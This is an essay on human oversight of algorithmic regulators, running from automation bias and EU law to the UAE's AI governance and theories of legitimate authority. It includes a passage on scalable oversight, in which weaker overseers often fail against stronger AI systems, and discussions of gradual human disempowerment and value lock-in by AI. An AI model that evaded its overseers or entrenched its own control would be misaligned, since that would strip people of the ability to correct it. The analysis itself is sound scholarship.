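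People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested students in a simulated cockpit in 1999. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 percent of certain events, while students whose aid usually worked but failed to alert them to these same events responded to 59 percent. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Even the most experienced group classified 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

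Not every study finds special deference to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. That is reassuring, but a supervisor who trusts software as much as a colleague may still approve its mistakes.

In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre published an experiment that tested human supervision directly. In it, 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from AI as they chose among applicants for jobs or loans. The professionals were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their supervision did not prevent discrimination. This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants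 worked in the professions concerned and some of the decisions were about loans.

In a study that Jacob Beck and colleagues reported the same year, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested image labels. Participants who had to correct the errors they found, instead of just flagging them, became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Labelling images is a low-stakes task, but the result suggests that a marketplace shouldn't make its employees fill in a long form for every suspension they reverse.

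Training may not solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received wrong advice in three cases averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice was always right. The training wasn't enough to prevent this gap, but the study can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

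Supervisors can also make good software's decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Human judgment can therefore be valuable, but an employer would have to find out which supervisors improve on the software.

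In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require officials to keep discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making officials comfortable using flawed software and by letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the people operating it.

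Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. This demanding standard could delay useful software for years. But for decisions such as stopping benefits, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence about the supervisors as well as the software.

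### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. A test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. American investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023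 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that usually needed no help, and people are bad at staying attentive in that kind of job.

A welfare clerk could be in a weaker position than Vasquez, who could at least have braked. Suppose the clerk confirms 400 decisions a day to stop benefits based on a risk score, has no access to the model, and has a manager who questions every reversal. If 100 of those decisions are wrong, her name will be on all of them. Naming a responsible person is therefore fair only if that person has the time and authority to do the job, which is a reason to name the manager who sets the workload.

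### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and demand human intervention.

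Much depends on the word "solely", because a company could employ someone to approve every suspension and then claim that a human had decided. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token involvement isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied this standard to the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

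Responsibility can also be lost when one company scores people and another uses the scores. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency could refuse to. If the marketplace bought risk scores from a supplier and nearly always followed them, the supplier could also come under Article 22.

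In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about 10 euros a month. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the credit agency had actually used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she can see.

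Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the experiments suggest that awareness may not protect them from it. Organisations that use the systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

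These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 still applies in the meantime. The list's entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud, and the list doesn't mention sales commissions, so much of what the marketplace's software does would probably fall outside it.

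### Tests of real oversight

Courts and auditors need a way to tell a working supervisor from a symbolic one. The override rate, the share of the software's decisions that the supervisor reverses, is easy to measure but can mislead. Suppose the marketplace's software suspends 1,000 sellers, 300 of them wrongly, and three employees each review all 1,000 cases.

| Employee | Suspensions reversed | Wrongful suspensions caught (of 300) | Justified suspensions reversed (of 700) |
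|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Tossing a coin | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Careful | 350 | 280 | 70 |

The employee tossing a coin has the highest override rate, so a high rate proves little about the quality of review. That quality depends on how many wrongful suspensions an employee catches and how many justified ones she reverses. An override rate close to zero is a warning sign when other evidence shows that the software makes many mistakes.

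The company usually doesn't know which suspensions were wrongful, but it can plant cases whose answers it knows. Airports test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the company slips 50 wrongful suspensions into an employee's queue and she reverses six, it learns that she catches about 12 percent. It should use invented sellers so that no real seller loses an account to the test.

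The time spent on each case is harder to misread. An employee who confirms 400 suspensions in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. If a seller's file takes ten minutes to read properly, she can't be doing that. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors weren't reviewing individual claims, however the software worked.

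When the supervisor sees the score also matters. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the computer's decision. Participants liked these designs least, so an employer who chooses software based on staff preferences may choose badly.

Finally, somebody must have the power to stop the system as a whole, since successful appeals alone didn't stop Robodebt. An auditor could ask who can switch it off without permission, whether anyone ever has, and what happened to that person's career. She could also ask the company to rehearse by turning the software off for a day and processing orders without it. If the company has dismissed everyone who knew how to do that, it has the authority to stop the system but can't do so in practice.

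### Software that supervises software

If human supervisors are too slow and too trusting, other programs could help them. In 2016 Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed "AI guardians", separate programs that would monitor the ones making decisions. In a tiered version, a simple program checks every suspension, a more capable one examines those that look doubtful, and people review the few that are still doubtful, plus a random sample of the others.

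This could greatly improve speed and coverage. Suppose the first checker misses 30 of the 300 wrongful suspensions, or 10 percent. If a second checker independently misses 10 percent of those 30, only three get through. But two checkers trained on the same old records may miss the same 30, just as banks that rent the same model reject the same people. The company should use different data or suppliers for each checker.

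Supervision is also harder when the program is more capable than its supervisor. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied chains in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They used four games to estimate how often this would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the better of two chess players would expect to score about 91 percent. Even in the most favourable game, the overseers won only about half the time, and they won less often against stronger opponents. Games are a rough model of regulation, and a program that checks payments may not be trying to defeat its supervisor, but adding tiers of oversight still doesn't guarantee control.

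Caputo would have judges defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover many decisions, so oversight wouldn't become more expensive with each case. But a system that meets the standards on average can still make a serious mistake in one person's case, so someone like Lena would still need her own appeal.

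Automated supervisors can find errors and help explain them, but they can't take the blame or make up Lena's lost income. If three programs all wrongly approve her suspension, the company still has to compensate her, and the manager who chose those programs has to explain why she thought they were good enough.

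## Can people still know and change the rules?

Suppose an employee reviewing the marketplace's suspensions notices that the software keeps suspending honest sellers who have moved, because a new address sometimes means a thief has taken over an account. She restores about thirty of these accounts a month, and the next month the software suspends another thirty. She supervises the decisions well, but to control the rule, she or her manager would have to know how the policy treats new addresses and be able to change it without causing problems elsewhere.

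People who live under a rule should be able to find out what it is and replace it if they dislike it. Learned rules can make both harder, and over the years people may formally keep the power to change them but become unable to use it. This could happen even while someone checks every decision, and it would matter even if the software made few mistakes and a named manager answered for each one.

### Fuller's eight conditions

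In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king called Rex who tries to give his country good laws and fails in eight ways. Rex decides each case as it comes, without general rules. He writes a code but keeps it secret. He judges people by rules he announces only afterwards. His next code is so obscure that nobody understands it, and the clearer version contradicts itself. He makes it a crime to sneeze or faint in front of him, which people can't help. He amends the code so often that nobody can keep up. When he finally has a decent code, his judgments don't follow it.

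Fuller drew eight conditions from these failures. Laws should be general, public, prospective (applying only to what people do afterwards), clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as announced. A rule can guide people only if they can find it, understand it and plan around it. Fuller thought a complete failure on any one condition left a country without a legal system, though he accepted that no country meets all eight perfectly.

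H. L. A. Hart rightly objected that a cruel law can meet every condition, so meeting them doesn't make a rule just. But a person who can't plan around a rule has a complaint even if its aim is good. Sellers who live on their earnings from the marketplace have to plan around its fees much as they would around laws.

| Condition | What the marketplace's learned policy does | Main cause of the failure |
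|---|---|---|
| General | Uses so many facts that some sellers form a class of one | Choice |
| Public | Stays secret | Choice |
| Prospective | Judges March's behaviour by April's version | Choice |
| Clear | Combines thousands of numbers without a stated reason | Learning |
| Consistent | Penalises slow shipping in one model and fast shipping in another | Choice |
| Possible to obey | Counts a seller's postcode against her | Choice |
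| Stable | Changes on the first of each month | Choice |
| Applied as announced | Departs from the summary on the help page | Learning |

The company could repair most of these failures and still use learning software. It could apply each version only to orders placed after that version takes effect, retrain once a year and leave out postcodes. The contradiction over shipping might arise because one model charges slow sellers more while another holds payments to very fast sellers. The second model would do this because fraudsters enter false tracking numbers within minutes. Written rules can also clash, but a lawyer can find the clash by reading them, whereas finding this one requires someone to run both models on the same orders.

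Some repairs have drawbacks. Twenty yes-or-no facts make 1,048,576 combinations, so many of the marketplace's 50,000 sellers could have a combination that no other seller shares. Using only five facts would put an average of about 1,560 sellers in each group, but the predictions would be cruder. Publishing the whole policy would show fraudsters how many fake sales they need. A sensible company might publish how it sets commissions and keep its fraud checks secret.

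Clarity is harder to repair because training rewards a policy for its score, not for being easy to explain. Engineers can restrict the software to policies that fit in a short table, but in some tasks this makes it less accurate. The gap between the policy and the announced rule has the same cause. Suppose the help page gives an honest summary that matches the software's decisions on 94 percent of orders. With 10,000 orders a month, 600 decisions contradict the rule that sellers have read. Clerks also depart from written rules, but a seller can quote the rule to them. The company could close the gap by making the learned policy the official rule, but sellers wouldn't be able to read it.

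### A separate command for every case

Some legal scholars see highly specific rules as the main attraction of learning software. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave it to judgment. Current Affairs' *How To Live Without Rules* (2018) illustrates the difference with dress codes. "No shirt, no shoes, no service" is a rule, although someone may still have to decide whether a string vest counts as a shirt. "Appropriate attire" is a standard that can cover clothes nobody thought of, but visitors may not learn what it requires until they arrive.

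The law professors Casey and Niblett (2017) argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". A person facing a legal choice would receive only the command for her own situation, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective.

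For example, a parliament might ask for as few road deaths as possible without making journeys take more than 5 percent longer. Software would predict the risk of a crash at each speed for a particular car, road and hour, and the dashboard would show the driver a limit of 71 kilometres an hour. If it started raining, the limit might drop to 58. The driver wouldn't have to guess what speed a court would consider reasonable, or follow a limit suited to average weather.

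The gain in precision could be large. Suppose 1,000 sellers join the marketplace in a month and 30 of them are fraudsters. If a fixed rule holds every newcomer's payments for fourteen days, all 970 honest newcomers wait. If the software sets a waiting period for each newcomer, it might hold payments only for the 200 who look riskiest, including 27 of the fraudsters. Then 173 honest newcomers would wait instead of 970, but three fraudsters would avoid the hold.

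But if Lena waits fourteen days and Kim doesn't wait at all, neither knows why. Under the fixed rule, Lena could see that Kim waited as long as she did. Defenders can answthat the fixed rule treated very different sellers alike, which isn't equal treatment either. That is true, but somebody has to decide which differences may count. Anyone can learn what was decided by reading a fixed rule, but Lena can't work it out from a command addressed only to her.

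People may not notice that they are doing worse than others. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models traded for people. The same bicycle sold for 38 dollars when a weaker model did the selling and 65 dollars when a stronger one did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost equally, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. A seller who sees only her own commission is in a similar position, although the experiment involved bargaining rather than commands from a regulator.

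Public debate would also change. If the limit on a road is 80, residents can campaign for 60 and a councillor can put it to a vote. If each driver has her own limit and it changes every few minutes, residents have no number to campaign about. They could argue over the software's goal instead, including how much longer a journey may take to save a life, and that might be a more honest debate than most debates about speed limits. But a small change in the goal could alter millions of commands in ways nobody could list beforehand, so voters would find it hard to tell what they were voting for.

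A microdirective can also be built into a machine so that no one can disobey it. A driver who exceeds the limit shown on her dashboard to get someone to hospital can explain herself to a judge, but she cannot make that choice if the car will not go faster. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is code destined to supersede law?*, report that some legal theorists expect computer code to become the most important means of controlling behaviour, alongside law or even in its place. The marketplace already works this way, since a seller cannot override a hold on her own money.

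### The United Arab Emirates' programme

In April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI to help write laws. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the new office would connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. AI would track the laws' daily effect on people and the economy and "regularly suggest updates". The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent and wanted to replace static laws with "living, responsive regulations".

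The government presented a white paper on the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that the Cabinet's secretariat wrote it with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. The paper proposes a "digital twin", a live computer model of all the country's regulation. According to a summary on UAE Legislation, a government website, the twin would propose amendments, simulate their effects and connect to enforcement and the courts.

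The white paper also guarantees that AI will assist legislators, not replace them, and that humans will make the decision at every critical point. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, put it more strongly in a panel discussion in Davos: "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (state news agency WAM, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons infers from the paper that the government envisages kill switches and audit trails, which would help a great deal if they exist.

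The programme moved closer to use in daily government in May 2026, when the UAE government unveiled four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. One handles tax audits and another purchasing. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) reports that the government aims to move half of all its services and operations to AI within two years.

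On 2 September the UAE Cabinet approved 32 AI advisers to analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and follow up on its decisions around the clock. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the advisory system weighs proposals against national priorities, connects them to earlier Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each subject. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that at the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system for issuing decisions "within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the advisers. The stated purpose was continuity and speed.

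The announcement left open who signs each of these decisions, and whether one can take effect if no minister acts. If it can, the software is deciding, subject to human override, rather than advising. The guarantee of human authority would hold whether a minister studied each recommendation or quickly approved a batch of them. A cabinet that took 40 items in a two-hour meeting would have three minutes for each, and supervisors with little time rarely overrule software.

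The most far-reaching part of the plan, the legislative system, was still in development in November 2026, according to Al Hammadi in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). She said the government hoped to open it to public bodies, legislators and lawyers the following year. Specialists would review the drafts it proposes. Using the example of an AI agent that issues a trade licence, she said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. These are good principles, but no one can yet compare them with how the system treats an applicant.

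In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), members of a national training programme said that the Cabinet's AI advisers would not replace ministers' judgment. One expected AI to go beyond advice in the next phase and help carry out decisions. Another called for clear arrangements for transparency, validation and accountability.

"Living" regulation also conflicts with Fuller's condition of stability, since a business can't easily plan around rules that change with the data. Pinsent Masons tells its clients to expect faster shifts in regulation. But governments can change laws quickly without learning software. According to WAM, the UAE had updated 90 percent of its federal legislation while its system was still in development.

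In the UAE, the guarantee that humans stay in charge protects the authority of officials. The Cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates make federal law. A selected electorate chooses half the members of the Federal National Council, but the Council's role is mainly advisory. Residents had little power over the rules before the software arrived, so it takes little power from them directly.

### How the power to change rules could fade

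The long-run argument starts from a machine regulator that works well. Suppose the marketplace lets software write its rules and the results are good for several years.

The company's staff gradually lose the skill of writing rules because they now only approve drafts, and the company doesn't replace those who leave. This decline can start before the software takes over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that once people expect software to take over a job, they and their employers have little reason to invest in learning to do it.

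Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skill when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had started using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. When the doctors later worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they started using AI. The patients or the workload may have differed between the periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. But the comparison covered only a few months, and a regulator's staff might go without practice for years.

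Managers may also stop checking for reasons that seem sensible. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a company whose software updates its own tax advice whenever the tax code changes. If the software is better than human specialists, the directors only need to make sure that it stays better, just as nobody checks a pocket calculator by hand. That comparison works for tasks with a right answer, but whether a commission is fair depends partly on what it is for, so more accurate software can't make human judgment redundant there.

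Meanwhile, other people come to depend on the system. Sellers' accounting programs connect to it, and the company writes contracts that assume monthly changes. Governments can create the same dependence on a larger scale. The UAE government unveiled FedAI in November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление* describes it as a common environment in which federal agencies can develop, deploy and manage AI agents. Sharing a platform saves money and makes security easier, but if many agencies rely on it, replacing it later means disrupting all of them.

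Switching the software off therefore becomes more expensive. Suppose the marketplace could return to written rules for 50,000 dollars in the first year. By the sixth, it would have to hire and train 40 people and rebuild its records, at a cost of 3 million dollars. Suppose also that the learned rules cost sellers 400,000 dollars a year more than the written rules. An owner who cared about sellers' losses as much as his own would switch back in the first year. In the sixth, he would need seven and a half years to recover the cost, so he might keep rules that everyone agrees are worse.

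He still has the right to change the rules, but he can't write good ones himself, and he has to ask the software what another rule would do. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians in the same position, who formally make the decisions but depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". If software also drafts and interprets those laws, it may produce rules that suit machines, and citizens may be unable to follow them without an AI assistant.

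### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make this part of a larger argument. They think economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. States that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and to respond to them less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every state could end up in that position.

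Competition would then make it hard to hold back, because a company or country that kept people in charge could fall behind those that didn't. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, used this reasoning in May 2026 when he warned that slow governments risk "a widening capability gap". Losing human influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another, for instance when companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of that profit on influencing the law. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people could permanently lose influence this way, and possibly go extinct, without any sudden seizure of power. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

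All of this is reasoning about the future, and the extreme outcome requires much more than the marketplace example does. AI would have to replace people in nearly every kind of work, in enough countries, before voters or governments stopped it. A regulator can lose the practical ability to change its rules just by losing staff and growing more dependent on its software, even if that software doesn't learn. The American tax agency still keeps its main file of individual taxpayers on a system from the 1960s, despite decades of attempts to replace it.

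The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the larger argument for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely because people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same from 1830. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predicted a global loss of power.

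His criticism is convincing about jobs, since workers know when they lose one, but less so about rules. If a seller's commission rises by half a percent for reasons she can't see, she is unlikely to start a movement, and she may not know that thousands of others have the same grievance. He also acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make protest harder still by helping governments predict and prevent it.

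### Lock-in

Resistance may also come too late if a choice has become hard to reverse, a condition social scientists call lock-in. Jedlička explains that technologies often become locked in less because they are better than because people have coordinated around them, spent money on them and built routines on them. Railways are his main example. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over track width by law in 1846, and the United States once had more than twenty incompatible widths.

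The American railways also show that people can escape lock-in. In 1886 companies in the South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, after months of preparation. They could do it because everybody knew what had to change and by how many inches. A regulator that no longer understands its learned policy would find it much harder to plan such a conversion.

Some philosophers worry more about the lock-in of values. William MacAskill used the term in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to mean that one set of values persists for an extremely long time. In the same year Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that sufficiently advanced AI could make this possible, because software can store and copy values exactly. A program can pursue the same objective for as long as somebody keeps it running, whereas human institutions lose or revise their values as officials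 retire and younger people disagree with them.

The worry that people could lose the ability to change the rules is speculative for today's software regulators, since the owner of a marketplace can rewrite the objective function in an afternoon. It is easier to find a milder form of the problem, in which a model trained on old decisions keeps applying the values of the people who made them. If the model's own decisions then become its next training data, it never learns from anyone's newer views. Language models may have a similar effect on what people believe. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue that these models learn people's views and then repeat them back. They found lasting drops in the diversity of users' ideas after new versions of ChatGPT's models were released, which fits their hypothesis but has other possible explanations.

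### Frozen versions and published rules

Defenders of learned rules can reply that a regulator need not keep changing them. The marketplace could train a policy, test it, publish it and leave it unchanged for a year, as a legislature does with a tax. Anyone could then test the published version on invented cases to see what it would do. Freezing it would meet Fuller's condition of stability, and would also prevent retroactive changes if each version applied only to new orders.

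With a frozen policy, the company would miss more fraud. Suppose it faces 100 frauds a month and catches 90 percent of them if it retrains monthly. A frozen policy also catches 90 percent in January, but fraudsters adapt and the rate drops by two points each month, to 68 percent in December. Over the year, the frozen policy misses 252 frauds and the retrained one misses 120. At 100 dollars a fraud, freezing the policy costs the company an extra 13,200 dollars. That seems cheap for a year in which 50,000 sellers know which rules apply to them, though a bank that loses 10,000 dollars to each fraud might reasonably disagree. The company could also freeze commissions and update only the fraud checks.

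Chen and colleagues defend learned market rules along these lines in their paper of November 2026. They want researchers to design markets in which learning software supplies information, quotes prices, settles claims or adapts the trading rule. In their notation, θ is the design, π\*(θ) is how people and software behave once they have adapted to it, and J is the aim, such as accurate prices at low cost. The designer solves

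maximise J(θ, π\*(θ)), provided that Uₕ ≥ U̲ₕ for every person h.

Uₕ is how well person h does, and U̲ₕ is a minimum, such as what she gets in the existing market. The designer must also choose a design that respects fixed commitments, such as contract terms and the right to dispute a decision.

A guaranteed minimum protects people from losing out under a new rule, but it can also lock in an old one. If the marketplace already uses rule A, which pays Omar 40,000 dollars, that amount becomes his minimum. The software then cannot choose rule B or rule C, because both pay him less, however much they help Kim and Lena. Choosing the minimum is also a political choice.

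Chen and colleagues grant that a learned policy "may be opaque, unstable, or exploitable through its updates". They propose training it beforehand, limiting what it can do, keeping human procedures for disputes, and using rules simple enough to follow. Updates would come between contracts, on a public schedule. If these restrictions remove the policy's benefit, they say, the fixed rule should be used instead. This is a fair test, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want the learned rule.

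The evidence so far comes only from simulation, and no one has run the tests with people. In a simulated market where traders bet on future events, designing the market's functions together, instead of tuning each one separately, raised the score from 2.62 to 4.69 and did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. Much of the benefit depended on batch trading, in which the market collects orders for a while and then carries them all out at one price. Slow traders went from an average loss of 3.4 to an average gain of 9.2. When versions of the language model Claude did the trading, batch trading still raised the score but no longer protected slow traders. Batch trading is a rule that people invented and can explain in a sentence, so the result also supports using software to find which simple rule works.

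### Can people read the rules they already have?

Other learned rules are also readable. Koster and colleagues' rule for sharing an investment fund can be shown on a chart, but only because they limited what the software could take into account. A regulator can ask for such limits from the start, or train a complicated policy first and then replace it with a simpler rule that imitates it, as in the common-pool game.

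Most people can't read the rules that humans write either. In 2012 the US National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers inside the tax agency, estimated that the federal tax code was almost 4 million words long. Congress had changed it about 4,680 times since 2001, more than once a day. Nearly nine in ten individual taxpayers relied on a paid preparer or on software. This human-written code does badly by Fuller's standards of clarity and stability, and a short learned table of tax rates could be an improvement.

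This is a strong reply to anyone who compares learned rules with an ideal statute book. But even in a long tax code, people can find, dispute and change a single rule, which is harder to do in a learned policy. A taxpayer who loses a deduction can ask her accountant which section removed it and argue in court about what a word in that section means. A legislator can propose deleting the section and leaving the rest alone. In a large learned model, no single number corresponds to a deduction. Engineers can retrain the model to treat one group better, but results for other groups may shift too, as they did for parents in Amsterdam.

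AI assistants may help people understand both kinds of rule. A free assistant that explains the tax code in plain language would help most taxpayers more than any simplification Congress is likely to pass. This would be less reassuring if the regulator also supplied the assistant, because a seller who asked whether her commission was fair would be asking the company that charges it.

A regulator can also keep it easy to return to written rules. The marketplace could publish a one-page alternative, with a flat commission of 10 percent and a five-day hold for newcomers, and have its staff apply it to a random 2 percent of sellers all year. This would cost the company some money in fraud and wages, and some of those sellers would get worse terms than under the software. But the staff would stay in practice, and the company could compare the two sets of rules every month. The owner would then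 know how much he would lose by switching the software off, without relying on the software for the estimate.

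## Would good results give a machine the right to regulate?

Suppose the camera marketplace's software wrongly suspends only one honest seller in 10,000, and its errors fall equally on every group by a fairness measure the sellers agreed on. An employee reverses any mistake within a day, an insurer pays for the lost sales, and a named manager answers for the system. The company publishes its rules and keeps them unchanged for a year, so they meet most of Fuller's conditions for law.

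No real system comes close to this ideal regulator. But most objections to machine regulators are about bad results or the lack of a remedy, and those don't apply to an ideal one. Any remaining objection must be about legitimacy, which is the right to make binding decisions, not the ability to make good ones. Kim might agree that the software was right to suspend her account and still ask why its judgment binds her.

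### Raz's case for results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that good results can be enough to justify authority. He thought an authority's job is to serve the people under it, and that a person should normally obey it if following its instructions would help her act on the reasons she already has better than her own judgment would. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that on this account she needn't understand the authority's reasoning, as long as she can assess its record. The account therefore seems to suit learning software well.

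Lena, for example, has a reason not to post camera batteries that could catch fire. If she relies on her own judgment, she sends out 6 dangerous batteries in every 1,000. If she follows the software, she sends out 1. If she follows it except when she feels sure it is wrong, she sends out 3, because she is sometimes wrong when she feels sure. Raz concluded that a legitimate instruction should replace a person's own judgment on the question, not just add to it as one more piece of advice.

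The argument's three premises are that Lena has reasons that don't depend on the software, that she acts on those reasons better by obeying the software, and that getting the answer right matters more here than deciding for herself. Raz added the third premise because some choices, such as whom to marry, are a person's own to make even if she makes them badly, though few people feel that way about choices involving batteries.

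On this view, the same regulator can have authority over one person and not another. An electrical engineer who never sends out a dangerous battery has no reason to obey the software. Raz accepted this, saying that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. But governments claim authority over everyone, and a tax office could hardly excuse every taxpayer who was better at economics than its staff.

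Raz's test also requires the regulator to serve the people it regulates. A commission set just below the point at which Lena would leave serves the owner's reasons, not hers, however accurately the software predicts that point. So most of what a profit-maximising marketplace does would fail the test. A tax is harder to judge because Kim and Omar both have a reason to pay their fair share but disagree about what is fair. Software trained on one person's answer can't show the other that it helps them act on their own reasons.

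### Estlund's objection

Suppose a retired accountant in a small town starts sending her neighbours tax bills. She works out a fair share for each household and spends the money on roads more wisely than the council does. Her neighbours may admire the roads, but few would think they owed her the money. Raz could answer that her bills don't help anyone while most people ignore them. But even if everyone paid, she would still seem to have taken a job that nobody gave her.

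The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake in her reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He is answering the argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Its premises are that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and that some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes. Its conclusion is that those people should rule. Estlund grants that such experts exist but denies that their knowledge gives them authority.

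He thinks political power has to be justifiable to every reasonable point of view among the people it binds. Reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, and can suspect that experts share a bias nobody has identified, perhaps because most of them come from similar families and schools. Software could pick up a bias like that from the records it learns from, since people made them. The ideal regulator is fair by every measure the sellers agreed on, but a seller could still reasonably worry that it is unfair by a measure nobody thought of, just as Amsterdam's engineers didn't think to measure fairness to parents.

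Estlund doesn't believe that authority always needs actual consent. In one of his examples, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger has to obey even if he never agreed to, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. This argument might justify software that halts trading during a market crash. It is weaker for software that sets commissions year after year, because there is time to ask the sellers who should set them.

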